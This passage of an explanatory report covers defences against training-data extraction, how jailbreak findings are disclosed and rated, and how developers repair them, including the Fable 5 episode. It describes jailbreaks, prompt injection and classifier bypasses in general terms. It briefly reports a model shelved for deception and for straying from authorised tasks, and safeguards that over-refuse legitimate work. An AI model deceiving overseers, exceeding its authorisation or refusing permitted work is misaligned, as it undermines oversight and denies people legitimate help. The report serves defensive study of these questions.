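An output filter instead compares the model's answer with a list of protected texts and blocks any match before the user sees it. Filters make extraction harder, and some of the Gemini results in the fine-tuning study were lower because Google's filters blocked the output. However, *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) describes a filter that stopped every exact copy but still let training data leak in slightly altered form. Near-copies are common, and in Google's Gemma 3 models they were roughly 24 times as frequent as exact copies, according to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025).

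A looser filter would catch more near-copies, but it would also block more legitimate quotations. Output filters also leave the memorised text in the model's parameters, because they act only after the model has generated an answer. If the garden shop's filter blocks a customer's address, the model can still reveal that address whenever the filter fails to recognise it. Users of an open-weight model can run it without the filter.

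A German court ruled that text memorised in a model's parameters can itself be an infringing copy, though Ahmed and colleagues noted in January 2026 that the ruling was under appeal. If other courts agree, blocking the output may not satisfy a copyright holder.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the trained model. A training procedure T is (ε, δ)-differentially private if the following holds for any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one record, and for any set S of possible trained models:

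Pr[T(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[T(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The probabilities come from randomness in training. A small ε means that adding or removing the record barely changes which models are likely to result. The δ term allows a small extra probability beyond that limit.

This definition directly limits membership inference. Let D contain the record and D′ leave it out, and let S be all the models for which the attacker's test answers "member". The probability on the left is then the true positive rate, and the one on the right is the false positive rate:

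true positive rate ≤ e^ε × false positive rate + δ

If ε is 2 and δ is negligible, a test with a false positive rate of 0.1% can find at most 0.74% of members. In the clinic example, the attacker would correctly name at most about seven patients, along with nine people who were never patients. The cautious test, which found 100 patients, would be possible only if ε were at least 4.6. The broad test would still be possible when ε is 2, because the limit is weak when the attacker accepts many false positives.

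The limit holds for any test, including those not yet invented, so it covers adaptive attackers. Neither deduplication nor a filter can guarantee this. The limit also constrains extraction, since *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024) describes membership inference as the most general form of data leakage.

To get this guarantee, developers cap how much each example can change the parameters at each training step, and they add random noise. Google used the method throughout the training of VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter model. *VaultGemma* (2025) reports an ε of at most 2 and a δ of at most 1.1 × 10^(−10). The developers tested the model on about a million samples of its training data and detected no exact or approximate memorisation, but they detected some in every other Gemma model they compared.

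Training with noise made VaultGemma much less useful, roughly comparable with ordinary models from five years earlier. On a test of general knowledge, it scored 11%, compared with 40% for an ordinary Gemma 3 model of the same size. Some of that gap may come from Gemma 3's newer design. Noise makes rare facts especially hard to learn, because a fact that appears in only one record looks much like a private detail.

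VaultGemma's guarantee also applies to sequences of 1,024 tokens, not to people or whole documents. Google included some documents up to seven times, and each copy counts separately. For seven copies together, the effective ε could be as high as 14, and e^14 is about 1.2 million, so the formula gives no useful limit on an attack's success, though an attack on the repeated text could still fail. A patient whose name appears in hundreds of notes would need a guarantee that treats all those notes as one record.

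Developers have to choose differential privacy before they train on the sensitive data. Applying it only during later fine-tuning protects the fine-tuning data but doesn't erase what the model already memorised. If a red team extracts a patient's record from a clinic's finished model, the clinic can add a filter quickly, but it would have to train the model again to protect the record with differential privacy.

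## How findings are reported, ranked and acted on

A hired red team usually knows whom to tell about a finding, but an outside researcher may have to work it out. If an independent researcher discovers a universal jailbreak that works on models from four companies, all four need to know. But they may want different details and set different conditions on publication, and one may have no channel for such a report.

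In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems that developers, security organisations and public databases use to collect reports of AI flaws and incidents. Many of the researchers they consulted didn't know that OpenAI and Anthropic accepted reports, or which flaws the companies wanted to hear about. Only three of the 12 systems allowed anonymous reports. The forms ranged from seven fields for one OpenAI programme to 53 for MITRE ATLAS.

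A short form is easier to fill in, but it may leave out what the developer needs to reproduce the problem. Claude, for example, has several versions and modes, and people can use it on Anthropic's website, through its API or inside another company's product. Developers therefore want to know the model, the version, how the researcher accessed it and even the country, because local law may matter. Most forms collected only the name of the model.

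### Where a report can go

Ordinary software flaws have a fairly clear reporting process. Under OpenAI's (2025) policy, which excludes jailbreaks, the company aims to acknowledge a report within three business days and then investigates how serious the flaw is. It asks the researcher to keep the flaw confidential while it works on a fix, and afterwards the two sides agree when to publish. OpenAI can also assign the flaw a CVE number, but generally does so only for software it distributes, not for flaws on its own servers.

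OpenAI (2026) launched a separate public bounty for safety problems in March. It also excludes jailbreaks, but it accepts prompt injection that hijacks a victim's agent if the attack works at least half the time. That threshold makes reports easy to confirm, but it is high for an attack that someone can repeat. An injection that works 10% of the time has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts.

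OpenAI and Anthropic instead invite reports of the most dangerous jailbreaks through private programmes, which concentrate on biological weapons. Anthropic also opened a channel for hacking-related jailbreaks after the US government restricted Fable 5. The terms differ considerably:

| Programme | What it accepts | Who can submit | Top reward | What the researcher may publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
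| OpenAI's biology bounty | Universal jailbreaks that defeat a set biology challenge | Accepted applicants | $50,000 | Nothing about the findings without permission |
| Anthropic's biology bounty | Universal jailbreaks that reveal detailed information about biological threats | Accepted applicants | $35,000 | No jailbreak, even a repaired one, without permission |
| Anthropic's cyber programme | Hacking-related jailbreaks of Fable 5 | Anyone | None | The finding, once the researcher and Anthropic have agreed on timing |

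In July, OpenAI doubled its biology reward from $25,000 to $50,000 and turned a temporary bounty for GPT-5.5 into a continuing one that starts with GPT-5.6 (OpenAI, 2026). It may pay smaller amounts for partial successes. Its general bug bounty has a much higher maximum. From November, an exceptional critical finding could earn up to $172,000 with bonuses (Pogorelec, 2026).

Under the terms in force in May 2026, Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* gives participants free access to a test version of its latest protected model and a set of harmful biology questions. The company scores how detailed and accurate the model's answers are, using an internal rubric and its "sole criteria and discretion". Participants know which questions they have to get the model to answer, but not exactly what counts as a good enough answer.

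The programme's confidentiality rules mostly bind participants, who may say that it exists and that they take part in it but need permission to say almost anything else. Anthropic may use, share or publish whatever participants submit, indefinitely.

### Coordinated disclosure of software flaws

If the researcher had found a flaw in software from four companies, the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University could have handled it. Since 1988, CERT/CC has taken reports from researchers, contacted the affected companies and helped them agree on fixes. Everyone keeps the details secret for a limited time, and CERT/CC publishes an advisory once fixes are available. The companies write the fixes, but no single company can control what the others learn or keep the finding secret forever.

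Researchers who haven't signed a secrecy agreement can follow similar rules for AI. Two of the teams that extracted training data did so, waiting 90 days before publishing. A deadline lets customers find out that they are exposed, but it doesn't guarantee a repair. The book-extraction attack still worked on some systems after the 90 days.

### The case against current practice

Barton-Cooper and Gleave (August 2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that AI companies have adopted a weaker disclosure system than software security already had. Barton-Cooper is a research manager at MATS, a programme for AI safety researchers, and Gleave runs FAR.AI. Their argument has three main parts.

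Many companies have no proper channel for reporting jailbreaks. Only OpenAI and Anthropic offered a concrete one, while Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI excluded jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. SpaceXAI directs reports about its models to an email address. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent that address a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon, and received only an automatic reply.

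Gleave has contacts at many developers through FAR.AI's testing, but describes uneven results. Companies listened, but they disputed how serious a finding was, decided for themselves when to update safeguards and did not guarantee they would act. A researcher without such contacts would presumably do worse, and may also break a company's usage rules by looking for harmful answers, without clear legal protection for doing so in good faith.

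The second complaint is about the non-disclosure agreements (NDAs) that keep bounty findings secret. It is unclear whether a participant who reports the four-company jailbreak to one developer can warn the other three. Barton-Cooper and Gleave add that the agreements leave governments and the public with little idea of how many serious jailbreaks exist or how quickly companies respond. Researchers who refuse to sign may instead post their findings on social media, where attackers can copy them before developers fix the flaws.

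Companies grade the findings themselves. A company that has advertised its model's resistance to attacks has a reason to classify an embarrassing jailbreak as minor, and outsiders can't check the grade because they haven't seen the rubric. Two companies may also rate the same jailbreak quite differently.

Fear of lawsuits might make this worse. Legal scholars warned in 2024 that a developer might avoid documenting risks because a victim could later use the record to show negligence. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that the same fear gives companies a reason to leave reports unanswered. This is plausible, but they have no direct evidence that it explains any particular company's failure to reply, and having too few staff to handle reports would produce the same result. Ignoring a report could also look bad in court if the researcher kept a copy.

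FAR.AI might benefit from greater demand for outside testing, which is a reason to read the argument carefully. But readers can check much of it against the companies' own terms, and the terms of both biology bounties support the complaint about secrecy.

### Reasons for secrecy and slow repairs

Publishing a working jailbreak before the developer has dealt with it is dangerous. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this and would keep full prompts and harmful answers confidential, but they object to secrecy without an end date. Under their proposal, researchers could describe a finding in general terms after a fix or a reasonable waiting period, and could tell governments and other affected developers before then.

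Some secrecy can also make sense after a repair. If the developer has blocked only one version of a jailbreak, a detailed account could help an attacker find the next version, or use the original on another company's model. This risk is probably greater for biological weapons than for hacking, where defenders have more use for the details. It may partly explain why Anthropic's biology programme is stricter than its cyber programme, although Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to pressure from the US government. But the risk doesn't justify stopping a researcher from saying that a universal jailbreak existed and how long the repair took.

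Google gives a different reason for excluding jailbreaks. It has said that a disclosure programme isn't the right solution because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". It relies instead on the reporting tools inside its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods let a defender block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples.

Both sides may be right, because they seem to mean different things by a fix. A company can often block a reported technique quickly while the general weakness remains for years. Its engineers need to know how the technique works to address either one. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried Google's tools, they could mark an answer as unsafe or report it as illegal, but neither option had a place to explain the method. Google's argument supports allowing more time for repairs, but it is a weak reason not to have a private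 channel.

Some independent testers set their own disclosure rules. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* divides findings by whether advance warning is likely to reduce harm. Transluce treats universal jailbreaks much like software vulnerabilities and warns the developer before publishing. It handles flaws this way only if malicious people could soon exploit them and a specific, feasible fix exists. It puts most problems with a model's behaviour in a separate category, and it wants to remain free to publish research that puts pressure on developers.

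That distinction is sensible, because there is little point in waiting for a fix that nobody knows how to make. But it leaves the tester to judge what the developer can feasibly repair, and Google disagrees with Barton-Cooper and Gleave about that.

### How the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale works

A shared rating scale would make companies' grades easier to compare. In July 2026, Anthropic published a draft scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS). It is working on the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other members of Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to Anthropic's strongest hacking models for defensive work.

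The scale has five levels. CJS-0 is for findings that are merely informational, CJS-1 to CJS-3 cover low, medium and high severity, and CJS-4 is critical. Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below it. Reviewers score a jailbreak on four criteria:

| Criterion | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Weaker models or common tools can do the same | It greatly speeds up even experts |
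| Breadth | How many different hacking tasks the technique works on | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort it takes to turn the technique into an attack | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | It took months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter is keeping it secret | It is already public |

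The reviewers add up the scores to get a provisional level, which they can raise but not lower. They might raise it if the developer has no quick way to block the technique, or if the technique is more dangerous when combined with another known weakness. If the capability gain is zero, they stop scoring and assign CJS-0.

Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, gives examples from both ends of the scale. A public prompt that switches off a model's safeguards for many hacking tasks is rated CJS-4, while a harmless demonstration of a database attack, taken from common tutorials, is rated CJS-0.

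Another of Anthropic's examples involves Log4Shell, a critical flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbreak had got a model to find the flaw that month, when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been large. A technique that worked only on that flaw would score zero for breadth, but reviewers could still raise the final level because the flaw was so dangerous. Today any security scanner can detect Log4Shell, so the same answer would give an attacker nothing new and the rating would be CJS-0.

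### Applying the scale to Amazon's finding

The US government restricted Fable 5 after researchers at Amazon prompted it to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then gave the same problems to other models. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tested, including the much smaller Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit code.

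If those tests are right, the reported answers gave an attacker little or no new capability. A capability-gain score of zero would make the finding CJS-0, however easy the technique was to use. The government had treated the finding as far more serious, so the rating depends heavily on the first criterion.

Anthropic's tests show that other models could match what Amazon's researchers had reported, but the technique might also have worked on harder problems. Testers would need to try it on vulnerabilities that weaker models can't find. Anthropic concluded that the technique hadn't exposed any abilities that distinguish its strongest model, but the company was judging a jailbreak of its own product. The rule against lowering a score offers little protection, because a developer that chooses the comparison can set the capability gain at zero from the start.

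### Objections to the scale

Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* argues that a scale maintained by the companies it rates will struggle to gain credibility. The writer would prefer to develop the scale through a body such as OWASP, which already has a draft scoring system for AI vulnerabilities. The writer is a founding member of that project, but the argument applies to any body that the rated companies don't control.

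The newsletter also draws a lesson from CVSS, the standard severity scale for software flaws, which US agencies used for years to decide how quickly to repair them. The basic score doesn't reflect whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or how important the affected system is, and the government has since replaced that approach. Likewise, the same jailbreak could be a nuisance in a customer-service chatbot but an emergency in an agent that controls a company's servers.

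CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) proposes criteria that would capture part of this difference. They include breadth, danger and availability, as well as whether a jailbreak works for one answer, a whole conversation or a long task carried out by an agent. The CJS criteria have no direct equivalent to that last measure. They are also written for hacking, so the researcher with a jailbreak for biological weapons would need a different scale.

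A jailbreak that a trusted researcher reports in confidence can score zero on discoverability, but the same jailbreak gets the full score once it is public. The difference reflects the immediate danger fairly well. But if developers fix the highest-rated findings first, a researcher might get a faster response by posting the jailbreak online.

For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using to cause devastating damage to power grids, Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary protections as soon as it confirms the severity. It is also setting up a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock. For other jailbreaks, it says only that the severity rating will help determine its response.

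### Sending one report to several developers

Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI, an open-source reporting tool, so that researchers would not have to fill in a separate form for every company. It grew out of a proposal by 34 experts. Longpre and Appel (2025) summarised that proposal in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* as a call for legal protection for researchers and better ways to share reports. The developers of FLARE-AI consulted 49 experts in 32 organisations. Researchers wanted a simple form, while the companies receiving reports wanted more detail.

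The tool is meant to satisfy both by showing only the questions that fit the case. Researchers must fill in six fields and can fill in up to 30. They don't have to decide whether they have found a "vulnerability" or an "incident", because the tool accepts both. It then produces a report in a standard format that software can read and suggests which organisations should receive it. Researchers can change that list, or download the report and send it themselves.

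CERT/CC may be the most useful recipient for a report of the four-company jailbreak. It can receive FLARE-AI reports through its existing system for software flaws. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, CERT/CC specialists review each report and, if they think it warrants action, contact the affected developers and the companies that build on their models. They can also issue a CVE number and a public notice. The jailbreak would then be handled much more like a software flaw.

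FLARE-AI was still a demonstration when it launched on 1 July 2026. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) explained in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that it could deliver reports only to a few organisations that had agreed to receive them. Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google advised on the design, but their advice does not commit their companies to answer a report. Public information covers how the tool works but not how many reports it has delivered or how many led to repairs.

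Developers can also warn each other. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has arranged an agreement for sharing information among members, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. If the researcher reported the jailbreak to one of them, that company could pass it on. Barton-Cooper and Gleave asked members to use the agreement heavily and to publish how much they use it. Without such figures, outsiders can't tell whether a report to one company usually reaches the others.

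In the longer term, they propose an independent clearinghouse that would grade each report, notify every affected company and the relevant government bodies at the same time, and set a limited period of secrecy. It would also publish how long each model's repairs took. CNAS would give a similar job to CAISI and the National Security Agency. The two agencies would reproduce each reported attack, try variants of it and test it on other companies' models. These tests could show whether a weakness is general before a developer declares it repaired.

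### What can oblige a developer to act

A company's release rules can lead it to act on a finding before the public sees the model. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) described more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks.

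No outside body forced this expensive decision on OpenAI, so internal standards can have real consequences. But the company wrote the standards and could have changed them. Shelving a model also protects customers from its weaknesses without fixing them. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, only new tests could show whether that model had the same problems.

After the dispute over Fable 5, Anthropic promised to investigate significant jailbreaks quickly, notify the US government and share the safeguards it builds in response so that others can test them. This comes closer to repair and retesting, but the promise is voluntary, and Anthropic decides which jailbreaks are significant.

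State laws mostly require transparency. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in 2025, requires large developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and to report certain serious incidents to the state. A jailbreak that a tester finds before it causes harm would usually not count as such an incident. But if a developer's plan promises to fix and retest certain findings, the state can seek a penalty when the developer breaks that promise.

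The European Union's AI Act goes further. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to carry out and document adversarial testing, and to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale harms to the public. A developer that confirmed a universal jailbreak for biological weapons would find it hard to argue that the Act allowed it to do nothing. Developers that sign the Act's voluntary code of practice agree to reduce any systemic risk they find unacceptable and then assess it again. This is a form of retesting, but it applies to the risk from the model as a whole, so a developer could meet the commitment without fixing every jailbreak, for example by restricting who can use the model.

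The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026, adds a check on companies' internal controls. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). An auditor could ask what happened to each finding, but hiring one doesn't oblige a company to repair anything. Minimum standards for the internal controls are due by 31 January 2027 and could require companies to record and retest each repair.

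## How developers repair what testers find

A developer who accepts a finding can block the reported input, retrain a classifier on examples of the attack, retrain the model itself or withdraw the model. The later options in this list usually stop more variants of the attack, but they also disrupt more of what already works.

| Repair | What goes in | What changes | Variants it should catch | Time to deploy |
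|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block the input | The reported prompt, or a pattern drawn from it | A rule in the software around the model | Copies and near-copies | Minutes to hours |
| Retrain a classifier | Examples of the attack, and harmless requests that resemble it | The classifier's parameters | Rewordings and other uses of the same technique | Hours to weeks |
| Retrain the model | Attacks paired with good and bad answers | The model's parameters | Related attacks, including some with unfamiliar wording | Hours for a small research model, probably weeks for a large commercial one |
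| Withdraw the model | A decision by the developer or a government | Who can use the model | All of them, on servers the developer controls | Hours |

Problems with agents or leaked training data often need a different fix, such as taking away a tool's permissions or training the model without the sensitive records.

### Blocking a known input

A rule that rejects only exact copies of a jailbreak fails as soon as someone changes one word. Developers can instead use a regular expression, a pattern that matches many similar texts. The garden shop could block any message with "lost" and "handbook" in the same sentence. That would stop many rewordings of the tester's story, but not one that used "mislaid" and "manual" instead. It would also block a message from a customer who wrote that they had lost their lawnmower handbook.

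Such rules are quick to write and easy to remove, so they are useful while the developer prepares a better repair. However, someone may mark the finding as fixed before that repair is made.

### Rapid response

By 2024, no defence against jailbreaks had proved invulnerable, and attackers had publicly broken one of the best within hours of its release. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposed that developers watch for new jailbreaks and respond to each one quickly, instead of trying to build a system that resists everything from the start. Developers would use a few examples of a jailbreak to build a defence against the whole technique.

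The main step is "jailbreak proliferation", in which a language model receives a successful jailbreak, summarises how it works and writes a new attack in the same style for a different harmful request. The researchers generated 1,000 such attempts for each technique. They then trained a classifier on these attempts, adding harmless requests from real ChatGPT conversations so that it would not learn to block everything.

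They tested this on six known techniques and three models, including GPT-4o. After retraining on one example of each technique, the classifier cut the average attack success rate by 99.6% for new attacks of the same kind and by 93.6% for variants that were not in its training examples. For example, one technique hid requests in a code, and the variant used a different code.

The researchers compared four other ways of using the generated attacks. Regular expressions written by a language model cut the success of the original techniques more than fifteenfold, but lost much more of their effect on the unseen variants. Generating more attacks from each example greatly improved the retrained classifier, while using a more capable model to write them helped only modestly.

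All five methods made the system refuse more harmless requests, though the retrained classifier added very few refusals. It may add more in practice, because the harmless requests used to train and test it came from the same collection. The researchers acknowledge that the classifier may partly have learned what that collection looks like.

These results are now mainly of historical interest because the models are out of date. The unseen variants were also chosen in advance, so nobody studied the repaired classifier and tried to get round it. The method assumes that the developer can recognise a successful jailbreak after it has happened, which may be the hardest part. Monitoring also has a drawback for customers. With Fable 5, Anthropic began requiring 30-day retention of customer data, partly to investigate jailbreaks.

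### Classifiers that keep retraining

By 2026 at least one company was using a similar process in a commercial product. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Sangfor Technologies, a Chinese security company, that repeatedly retrains a small classifier. The system deals with new jailbreak techniques and with harmful subjects that the classifier was not trained on, such as gambling, where a bank noticed requests for help getting through.

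For a new technique, staff supply at least 30 examples. A language model infers the rewriting rules behind them and uses those rules to rewrite a stock of harmful and harmless requests. Because the classifier also trains on harmless requests in the unusual style, it should learn that the style alone is not dangerous. For a new subject, the harmless examples cover the same subject, such as text that discourages gambling, so the classifier can't succeed by blocking everything on the topic.

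The system also looks for subjects that nobody has reported. It measures how far each conversation is in meaning from its ten nearest neighbours in the training data. When at least 30 unusually distant conversations form a cluster, staff examine it. New jailbreak techniques vary too much for this method, so Sangfor relies on people to find them through customer feedback, its own red-team exercises, recent papers and security forums.

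Each round uses about 4,000 training examples and focuses on the kinds of mistake the current classifier makes. Responding to a new threat took 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the manual process. Over two months, the system closed 14 of 15 new threats without staff taking over. A threat counted as closed once the new classifier met the team's own standard, and some of the researchers work for Sangfor. This is good evidence that fast retraining is practical, but weaker evidence that attackers couldn't get past the new classifier.

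*DARWIN* (2026) trains a classifier against an attacking program that keeps developing new attacks. The classifier caught an average of 95.0% of unsafe inputs across nine benchmarks, more than any of the classifiers it was compared with. That figure doesn't measure how many harmless requests it blocked, and because the classifier missed an average of one unsafe input in 20, an attacker who can retry still has a good chance of getting one through.

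A classifier can also miss disguised requests that a more capable model understands. *JPU* (2026) adds that filters often slow a system down and raise false alarms. Developers can avoid the extra filter by changing the model itself, but *JPU* says most of these defences are also static, which leaves them open to adaptive attacks.

### Retraining the model with ARES

Developers commonly train a language model using a reward model, a second model that scores its answers. The language model learns to produce answers that score well. If the reward model gives high scores to some harmful answers, further training can reinforce the weakness the developers wanted to remove.

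Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *ARES*, therefore attacked and repaired both the language model and the reward model. Their attacking model built each prompt from a harmful topic, an identity for the user, a task and a plausible justification. It also wrote a harmful answer and a safe one. The researchers checked whether the language model gave harmful answers and whether the reward model scored harmful answers too generously. When a combination succeeded, the attacking model became more likely to reuse those parts.

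The researchers first repaired the reward model by training it to prefer the safe answers. They then used its scores to retrain the language model. In both stages, they mixed in ordinary helpful answers and examples of requests that a model should not refuse. The whole process took about 13 hours on eight high-end processors, including nine hours to find weaknesses.

The attacker found weaknesses at a rate of 63.5% in the first round and 4.3% in a second round against the repaired system. On HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, the share of safe answers rose from 75% to 95%. Wrong refusals on a set of harmless requests rose from 7% to 10%, although the model had refused 11% of them before the researchers trained it. Scores on general knowledge and school mathematics stayed close to the original model's.

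That is a large improvement, but the test was narrow. It used Qwen3-1.7B, an open-weight language model far smaller than leading commercial ones. The attacks were single text messages built from a fixed list of parts. The attacker adapted by choosing better combinations of these parts, whereas a person could invent an approach that isn't on the list. Liang and colleagues say that ARES may miss attacks that use long inputs or images, and that they didn't design it to stop the strings of odd characters that some automated searches produce. It is not yet known whether ARES would work for agents.

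The researchers also report that removing the remaining weaknesses typically increases over-refusal sharply. Many of the failures left after the repair involved ambiguous requests on which people could reasonably disagree. However, the researchers base their claim about over-refusal on a qualitative reading of those failures, without figures from a third round that tried to eliminate them.

The best numerical support comes from another of their experiments. When they left out the examples of requests that the model should not refuse, safe answers on a second set of harmful requests rose from 97% to 99%, but wrong refusals rose from 10% to 19%. For most chatbots, two more percentage points of safety would not justify nearly doubling the wrong refusals, though they might for a chatbot that could help someone build a biological weapon.

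Retraining a large commercial model would take longer, if only because the developer has to check that everything else the model does still works. Retraining can change billions of parameters, so it may also weaken an older repair, and the developer may not notice if nobody tests that repair again.

### Withdrawing a model

Withdrawing a model protects against attacks that nobody has discovered yet, and a developer can do it within hours. But it also stops all legitimate work, and customers may move to a model with weaker safeguards. The developer still needs another fix before bringing the model back. Withdrawal doesn't affect copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

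### Why Fable 5 went offline

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 shared an underlying model with Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered only to selected organisations because of its hacking abilities. The public product therefore differed from the restricted one mainly in its safeguards. In the month before the launch, Anthropic had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on these safeguards. Government and private testers had also spent thousands of hours attacking them without finding a universal jailbreak.

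Within days, researchers at Amazon found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code that exploited one. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, report that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to raise it with the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so that day. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), at least five other companies also called officials.

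At about 1 p.m. on 12 June, the government told Anthropic to take both models down within 90 minutes. An Anthropic source told Axios that officials gave no details of the threat. An export-control order followed in the late afternoon. It required a licence before Anthropic could give any foreign national access, including those who lived in the United States or worked for the company. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had shut off both models for everyone.

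The order cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. An export-control expert told Reuters that the Commerce Department had never used this power before. Other experts doubted that the power covered models that customers use remotely.

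### Two accounts of how serious the jailbreak was

Herrera and Nolan report that administration officials maintained the bypass had unlocked dangerous hacking abilities. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026) goes further, describing a workaround that unlocked the full hacking abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. WIRED's *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House Over Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports that the White House asked the National Security Agency (NSA) to help review the problem, and the agency replied that it believed someone could remove Fable 5's guardrails.

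Anthropic said the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix any flaws. The demonstration it reviewed had turned up only a few minor, known vulnerabilities. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation and told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions that ordinary defenders ask. More than 80 security executives and experts signed a letter supporting Anthropic's position.

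The two sides also disagree about how Anthropic responded. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, alleged that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said the jailbreak was not a serious risk and refused to fix it, according to Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*. A source close to the company told Fox Business that Anthropic had never refused to fix anything and hadn't received any details.

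The two sides may disagree partly because they were asking different questions. The NSA assessed whether someone could remove the safeguards, while Anthropic relied on its tests showing that other models could produce the answers in Amazon's report. Anthropic has the stronger case about the answers themselves because it named the models it tested, while most of the government's account reached the public through unnamed officials and without technical detail.

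Anthropic's own rules complicate its case, though. Its published list of what Fable 5's classifiers should block includes developing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a vulnerability. Anthropic's stated reason is that attackers can build exploits from public reports of a flaw. Amazon's researchers obtained exploit code, so the classifiers seem to have missed the kind of output they were meant to block, even if every other model could have written it.

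### The new classifier and its cost

Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the behaviour Amazon had described. Anthropic says the classifier stops the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the remaining cases the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. When the classifier blocks a request, the system tells the user and passes the request to the less capable Opus 4.8.

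On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, referred to an official evaluation of the risks "now presented" by the models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman report that, in a letter seen by Reuters, Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. The restrictions lasted 18 days, but that period included negotiations, so its length doesn't show how long the repair took.

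Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but did not say how much more often. Fable 5 was already blocking a lot of legitimate work before the repair. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations couldn't fully evaluate the model before its suspension because it refused some test prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8.

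A developer can sometimes reduce a classifier's false alarms by defining the boundary between harmful and harmless requests more clearly, instead of simply making the classifier less strict. Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted experts, produced new training data from the rules and retrained the classifier. In its tests, the number of biology requests passed to a weaker model fell by about 85%.

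Users could then get help with tasks such as interpreting lab results, while virology, toxicology and other subjects with both helpful and harmful uses stayed blocked. Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier still generally catches dangerous requests, but doesn't report how many the classifier misses. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the change weakened protection.

### Which of the four questions have answers

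The published figures answer the four questions about a repair unevenly:

| Repair | Reported attack | Close variants | Adaptive attackers and later releases | Ordinary users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid response (2024) | Success rate down 99.6% on new attacks of the same kind | Success rate down 93.6% | Not tested | Slightly more refusals |
| ARES | No separate figure | Rate of weaknesses found down from 63.5% to 4.3% | Tested only against an attacker with a fixed list of parts | Wrong refusals up from 7% to 10% |
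| Fable 5's new classifier | Blocked in over 99% of cases | No figure | No figure | More false alarms, but no figure |

For Fable 5, only the first question has a numerical answer, and it is imprecise. "Over 99%" could mean that 0.9% of attempts get through or that 0.01% do. If attempts were independent, someone who made 100 would have about a 60% chance of at least one success in the first case and about 1% in the second.

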